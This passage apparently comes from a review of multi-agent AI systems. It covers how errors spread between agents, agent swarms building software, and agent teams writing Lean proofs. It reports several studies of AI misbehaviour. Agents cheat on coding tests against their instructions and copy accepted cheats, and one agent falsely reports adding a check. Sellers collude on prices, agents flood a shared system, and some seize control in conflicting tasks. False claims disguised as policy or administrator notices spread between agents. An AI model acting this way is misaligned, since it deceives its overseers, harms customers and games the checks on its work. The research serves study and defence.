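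If the transmission rate per link stays the same, the difference between the two structures grows with team size, because Λ is N−1 in a fully connected team and √(N−1) in a star. With τ = 0.1 and r = 0.5, a claim spreads in fully connected teams of more than 6 agents, but only in stars of more than 26.

Star-shaped systems are much more vulnerable to errors in the central agent than to errors in the other agents. When Xie and colleagues planted an error in the central agent, it reached every agent in both star-shaped systems they tested. When they planted it in a different agent, the infection rate was 9.7% in one system and 15.9% in the other.

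The threshold is not a reliable test of safety. In two one-way chains, errors passed down the line to 89% and 100% of the agents, although the formula predicts that errors never grow in such chains. Λ is 0 there because no message returns to an earlier agent. Xie and colleagues call the threshold a heuristic and caution against using it as a guarantee.

How far a claim spreads also depends on how it is presented. The errors that reached almost everyone began as notices in an agent's system instructions, which agents tend to trust. When Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely corrupted the final result, but when they presented it as company policy or as verified by an administrator, it did so at least 85% of the time in five of the six systems. An agent's honest mistake may neither appear in system instructions nor seem to come from an authority, so these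 experiments probably overstate how easily ordinary errors spread.

### Blocking false claims

Xie and colleagues' remedy is a program that intercepts messages between agents. It splits each message into claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. It lets through claims that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the program returns the message to the sender for correction. It marks other claims as uncertain or checks them against a knowledge base, depending on how strict the setting is.

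The experiments tested three settings against plain and disguised false claims. The table gives averages across three systems and includes agents reviewing their own messages as a comparison.

| Defence | Final result free of the false claim | Tokens per usable, correct result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,700 | 92 s |
| Fast setting | 89% | 21,200 | 150 s |
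| Balanced setting | 93% | 30,800 | 180 s |
| Strict setting | 94% | 57,600 | 218 s |

The fast setting achieved most of the benefit. The strict setting added five percentage points but used almost three times as many tokens. When the program screened claims but did not block any, only 3% of final results were free of the false claim, about the same as with no defence.

In the two teams of four, the fast setting reduced the transmission rate from 0.42 to 0.07 in the star team and from 0.26 to 0.05 in the fully connected team. The share of agents that ended up holding the claim fell from about 80% to under 20%. But the estimated recovery rate also fell to zero, so both teams remained above the threshold. According to the model, the remedy slowed the spread enough to protect a short task, but the claim would keep spreading in a longer one.

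Removing links between agents also slows the spread of errors, but it deprives agents of useful information. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, calculate when a network can be accurate without letting errors multiply. In their example, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time and improve their answers by majority vote with their neighbours. Each agent needs 16 neighbours to reach 90% accuracy. If agents adopt a third of the errors they are exposed to, errors start to multiply above 25 neighbours, so networks with 16 to 25 neighbours per agent meet both requirements. If agents adopt two thirds, errors start to multiply above 12 neighbours, and no network meets both.

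This conflict arises only if each new link adds to an agent's total influence. Niu and colleagues prove that if an agent's total influence is fixed and divided among its neighbours, the number of links does not affect whether an error begins to multiply. The similar growth rates in Xie and colleagues' two teams would fit this explanation, although those teams also ran on different software.

### Learning to cheat

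An agent can also copy behaviour that it knows is against the rules. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in total, most running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, and fixed the design and analysis of each experiment in advance.

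The agents received programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. Their instructions were not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer.

When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16, with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, 33% cheated, although the record was still empty. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. In a separate comparison, 30 of 68 agents cheated when the instructions included this sentence, and 4 of 68 cheated when they did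 not.

Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Teammates worked on the same problem, so part of this gap may exist because some problems were easy to cheat on. Vaid therefore also ran an experiment that controlled how many accepted cheats each agent saw.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
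| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Many of these agents had a threshold of one in Granovetter's riot model, meaning that a single example was enough to make them join in. Further examples had much less effect.

Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. When the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents both permission and a method. The sentence about acceptance increased cheating without showing agents how to cheat, which suggests that permission mattered. The copying of rejected cheats suggests that the method mattered too.

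### Cheating in a network of 256

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours but not whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the remaining agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents.

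Copying does not explain all of the cheating. In the first round, at most six of the 191 remaining agents, or 3%, could have seen the planted cheat, but 11% cheated. Some may have cheated because they saw honest code fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did after seeing an empty record. The task also mattered, since no agent cheated on a second problem. If the comparison of 44% with 2% includes agents working on that problem, it overstates the effect of having a cheating neighbour.

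Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them. In small teams, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if the record showed that the system had accepted the earlier cheat, compared with 20% if the record did not show whether it had.

Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, also found large differences, but in their experiments an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A model's resistance to one kind of cheat may therefore be a poor predictor of its resistance to another. Hu and colleagues also derive a threshold for when cheating spreads along a chain of agents. It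 spreads if agents readily copy cheats and seldom solve the task honestly, because frequent honest solutions would dilute the bad examples.

Outside controlled experiments, it is harder to tell how much agents pick up cheating from each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of agents in which bad behaviour seems to have spread through a message board. But agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so reading it may not have been the main reason they cheated.

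### Copying and retaliation

Reciprocity can also turn one defection into many, because a tit-for-tat player defects in response to harm. Vaid's agents lost nothing when a teammate cheated, but they learned that cheating worked and that the system might accept it.

Forgiveness limits the damage between agents that reciprocate, but when agents learn by example, accepting one agent's cheating encourages others to copy it. Contagion strategies are meant to deter a first defection by the threat that it will spread, but in Vaid's experiments a cheater lost nothing when others copied it.

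Agents that have seen cheating accepted can also keep cheating on a new problem. When Vaid gave agents a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen a cheat accepted and 32% if it had not. Replacing agents between tasks could therefore limit the spread, although some cheating might still spread through their notes.

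Targeted sanctions are also less effective against copying, because a public record of the offence shows others how to commit it. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then. Vaid has not yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would stop them from spreading.

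## Agent teams doing software and mathematics

In 2026, teams of AI agents wrote computer-checked proofs of some of the hardest theorems in mathematics. Other teams, asked to build a computer game, abandoned much of their code. Stronger models probably explain part of the difference, and the way the teams divided and checked their work also explains part of it.

### Building a game together

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the game project, in which swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to create a text-based fantasy game playable in a browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository. To add code, an agent opened a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the common version. If two requests change the same code in different ways, someone has to reconcile them before both can be merged.

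With two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of requests the agents merged fell steeply as the swarm grew. Swarms of 80 agents opened 876 requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but completed few of them. The requests often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them.

The unanimity formula may explain why swarm size matters here, since a change merges smoothly only if it conflicts with none of the other agents' changes. If any two agents' changes have a 1% chance of conflicting, independently of other pairs, a change avoids every conflict 91% of the time in a swarm of 10 agents but only 45% of the time in a swarm of 80.

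Two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, merged most of their requests, mainly because their agents hardly worked together. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files, so its changes had little to conflict with. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, merged most of its requests while its agents worked on shared files.

Anthropic also tried putting the agents in fixed types of team or making one agent the chief executive, but neither made much difference. With every model, the games were bad: they did not run at a speed people could follow, and their interfaces were baffling. Agents' changes can therefore fit together well enough to merge at a high rate and still produce a bad result.

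### Hunting bugs side by side

Agents did much better at a task in which they did not depend on one another. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents could talk on a forum, and they reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided which reports were new and valid.

With Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working alone on assigned parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the main directories where the lone agents had to look. Within those directories, the two methods found about as many flaws per token.

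The swarm misses a flaw only if all 45 agents miss it, because one agent's miss does not spoil the others' work. If each agent had only a 5% chance of noticing a particular flaw, 45 independent agents would find it 90% of the time. Real agents are less independent, and they choose where to look. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, and the lone agents found nine that the swarm had missed.

### Copies that choose alike

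Agents running on the same model often make the same choice even when they have many options. In an early version of the game project, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. When Anthropic asked a swarm to build something impressive, more than half of the agents chose one of two kinds of program. These agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

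This similarity between the agents did more damage in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where they could communicate. They all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. A threshold rule can tolerate a few defections in each round, but it fails when every agent defects in the same round.

In another experiment, the agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. They flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. One agent sending requests that often might have done little harm, but many agents did it.

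Similarity between agents can also help them cooperate. In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. This cooperation benefited the sellers at their customers' expense.

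Anthropic picked these examples from many experiments, so they show that correlated choices happen, but not how often. Agents in ordinary use will have different histories and often run on different models, so Anthropic expects them to vary more. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

### Trust and incompatible instructions

Agents that think alike can also fail to use information that only one of them has. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were scattered among individual agents. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on other models. A single agent that had all the facts was almost always right.

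Believing every dissenter would not solve the problem. In a separate test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As that scout lied more often, accuracy stayed near 85% with Mythos 5 but fell to 62% with the Sonnet models. Making agents more suspicious would help against the lying scout, but it would also make it harder for a lone agent with decisive facts to persuade its group.

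A group can also break down without any agent malfunctioning at the start. In another experiment, three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran this 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent prevailing by force or never reached a settlement. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent also prevailed by force at first, but the agents later agreed on a truce. A failure rate per agent cannot describe this kind of breakdown, because it came from the combination of instructions.

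### Sorting the failures

Mert Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, looked for patterns in the traces of agent teams. Expert annotators sorted the failures into 14 types, which form three groups:

- Specification: the roles or the task are badly defined from the start.
- Misalignment between agents: the agents work at cross purposes or fail to pass on what others need.
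- Verification: nobody checks the work properly before the team accepts it.

In CooperBench, a coding agent reported adding a check that it had not added. The false report would fit the second group, and its partner's inability to verify it would fit the third. Failures can therefore overlap, and fixing one stage may not be enough.

Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed this work and 26 other papers on the failures of agents. They found that the effort of coordinating often cancels out the benefit of a team. Researchers knew about such problems long before language models. But today's agents usually receive their roles and exchange messages in ordinary language, without a formal protocol, which creates new ways to misunderstand one another. Only two of the 27 papers were mainly about coordination between agents, so the evidence on this point is thinner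 than the review's size suggests.

The review also shows how much a dependable check can matter. In one study of ten leading agents, making several attempts at a task did not reliably help, partly because the agents could not tell which attempt had succeeded. On a travel-planning benchmark with many simultaneous constraints, stronger reasoning models produced acceptable plans about 10% of the time, compared with about 65% for the best reported system, which added formal verification programs and critics.

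### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Mathematics allows a much stricter check, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete Lean proof of the theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive integers when n is greater than 2. The agents followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's original proof, published in 1995. The work took 11 days, 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code.

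Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform that organises the work differently. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, explain how it works:

1. An agent posts the exact statement of a theorem, which nobody can change afterwards.
2. An agent proves the theorem outright, or proves it on the assumption that certain smaller theorems are true. Any of these that still lack a proof become tasks for other agents.
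3. The platform checks each proof separately. It accepts a proof only if it establishes exactly the posted statement, without gaps or extra axioms.
4. Once all the smaller theorems have proofs, the platform marks the larger one as proved.

The resulting graph shows every agent which theorems still need a proof. It also lets agents work on related problems without the conflicts the game builders had, because they use one another's theorems but never edit one another's proofs. Chen and colleagues note that in other large Lean projects, where agents edit a common body of code, all changes must pass through a single queue, which becomes the bottleneck.

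This independence led to a lot of repetition. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* quotes Claude's own assessment that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files were copies of code from elsewhere in the project. One basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files.

### Catching false statements

Lean checks whether a proof is valid, but not whether the statement is worth proving or means what its writer intended. Agents may spend days trying to prove a false statement. In the Fermat project, other agents therefore usually reviewed a statement before anyone worked on it, and caught several false ones early.

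The reviewers also made mistakes. On the last day, an agent approved a false lemma because the argument for it seemed convincing. Another agent then worked through a specific case and found a counterexample before anyone had tried to write a proof. About an hour and a half before the project finished, an agent objected to a different lemma that a reviewer had approved. The reviewer rechecked its reasoning, found the error and decided to post a correction. All the agents were versions of Claude, so their judgements were probably correlated. Calculating an example seems to have been a more independent check than rereading the same argument.

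Agents on the platform can also prove that a statement is false. In another project, an agent built part of a proof on a statement that a second agent later disproved. The first agent added a missing condition, and Chen and colleagues report that the corrected statement completed that part of the proof.

A true statement can still differ from the intended one. Chen and colleagues warn that such a mistake affects everything built on it, and cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements faithfully expressed the original mathematics. They therefore ask people to check a project's final theorem, its definitions and its main intermediate results. People do not need to check the thousands of smaller lemmas, because a true but unintended lemma may be useless but cannot make the final theorem false.

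Checking each theorem separately could also miss two theorems that rely on each other. After the platform had marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, Anthropic's team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single Lean project. One outside program confirmed that the final statement was the intended one. Another, a separately written version of Lean's core checker, accepted the whole proof, which reduces the risk that a bug in Lean let an error through.

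### How checking changes the arithmetic

Without reliable checks, a project of this size would almost certainly contain errors. By the unanimity formula, a 90% chance that all 29,511 theorems were correct would require a failure rate of about one in 280,000 per theorem.

When Lean rejects a proof, an agent can try again, and the rest of the project remains sound. If nine out of ten attempts failed, the agents would need about 295,000 attempts on average to prove all the theorems, which would take a lot of computation but is possible. The number of attempts grows in proportion to the number of theorems, whereas without checks the chance of success shrinks exponentially.

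Machine checking provides safety but not liveness, because it stops a team from accepting a wrong proof but doesn't ensure that the team finds a right one. In Anthropic's failed attempts, the agents were also writing Lean, so they had the checker, but they lacked a shared record of what remained to be done. Retrying also helps only if a later attempt can succeed, so the project stops if every copy of a model gets stuck on the same theorem.

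Proof checking also leaves less room for the kind of cheating Vaid observed. An agent on Prove2Me cannot pass by proving an easier theorem, because its proof must establish the exact statement posted. Most software has no equally complete specification, and nobody could have written one for an enjoyable fantasy game.

### The classification of finite simple groups

The method has since worked on an even longer proof. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetries, and about 100 mathematicians wrote some 15,000 pages to classify them. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced a Lean proof of the classification that is 43.1 million lines long.

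People played a larger part in dividing this work. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows the plan the agents received at the start, with 108 milestones drawn from 139 papers and books. The project also had about 380 smaller tasks, according to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. As in the Fermat project, Lean checked every logical step.

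The published mathematics also contained errors. Most were minor, but Axiom lists 34 noteworthy points where the team had to depart from the literature. The most serious error was in a 1986 proof, which relied on a claim that is false for one group. 虎嗅网 reports that the team worked with two experts on the classification to prove a new theorem that gets around the error.

The classification was nevertheless correct. Errors in a long proof do not always make its conclusion false, because mathematicians can often prove the same result another way. The unanimity formula therefore overstates the risk that the theorem is false, though not the risk that the written proof contains an error. The definitions need more care here than for Fermat's theorem, since stating the classification requires describing every family of groups on the list precisely.

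A team led by Tsinghua University had already completed part of the classification with a system called FormaTheoria. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that the system's longest chain of results, each depending on the one before, had 458 levels. FormaTheoria ran independent tasks in parallel but made changes that could affect the whole project one at a time. This approach was 4.2 times as fast as doing everything in sequence. The system also recorded failed approaches to avoid repeating them, and passed doubtful cases to people.

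### Ten thousand agents

OpenAI used a far larger team to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they can. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*, roughly 10,000 agents worked in parallel. According to OpenAI's timeline, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents had their solution after about 88 hours, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it.

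In the Fermat project, by contrast, Lean checked each theorem as the agents went along. A check at the end can stop a team from publishing a wrong proof, but not from spending days on a wrong idea. Wasted work matters less when agents search for a proof than when they build a long one. If many of the agents were trying different approaches, only one had to succeed and the others' failures wasted only computing time, so a team of 10,000 could succeed even if most of its work was wasted.

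### What the successes leave out

Published successes are weak evidence of how often such teams fail. OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, and in September it announced one solution. If ten independent projects each had a 20% chance of success, there would be an 89% chance that at least one succeeded. Anthropic mentions its failed attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem, but not how many there were.

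The successes also do not show how much team size mattered. Chen and colleagues compare two projects that translated mathematics textbooks into Lean. One used about 30,000 agent runs and produced 130,000 lines of code, while the other used six agents on their platform and produced 151,000. Because the projects used different books and models, Chen and colleagues caution that the comparison cannot separate the platform's effect from that of better models. It does suggest that a small team that divides its work well can match a huge one.

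Failure rates per agent are also missing. A finished proof contains only the accepted work, so it looks the same whether agents failed in 10% of attempts or 90%. A platform that checks every submission could easily count the rejected ones. Researchers could estimate how ε changes as a team grows by comparing those counts across repeated runs of the same project with teams of different sizes.
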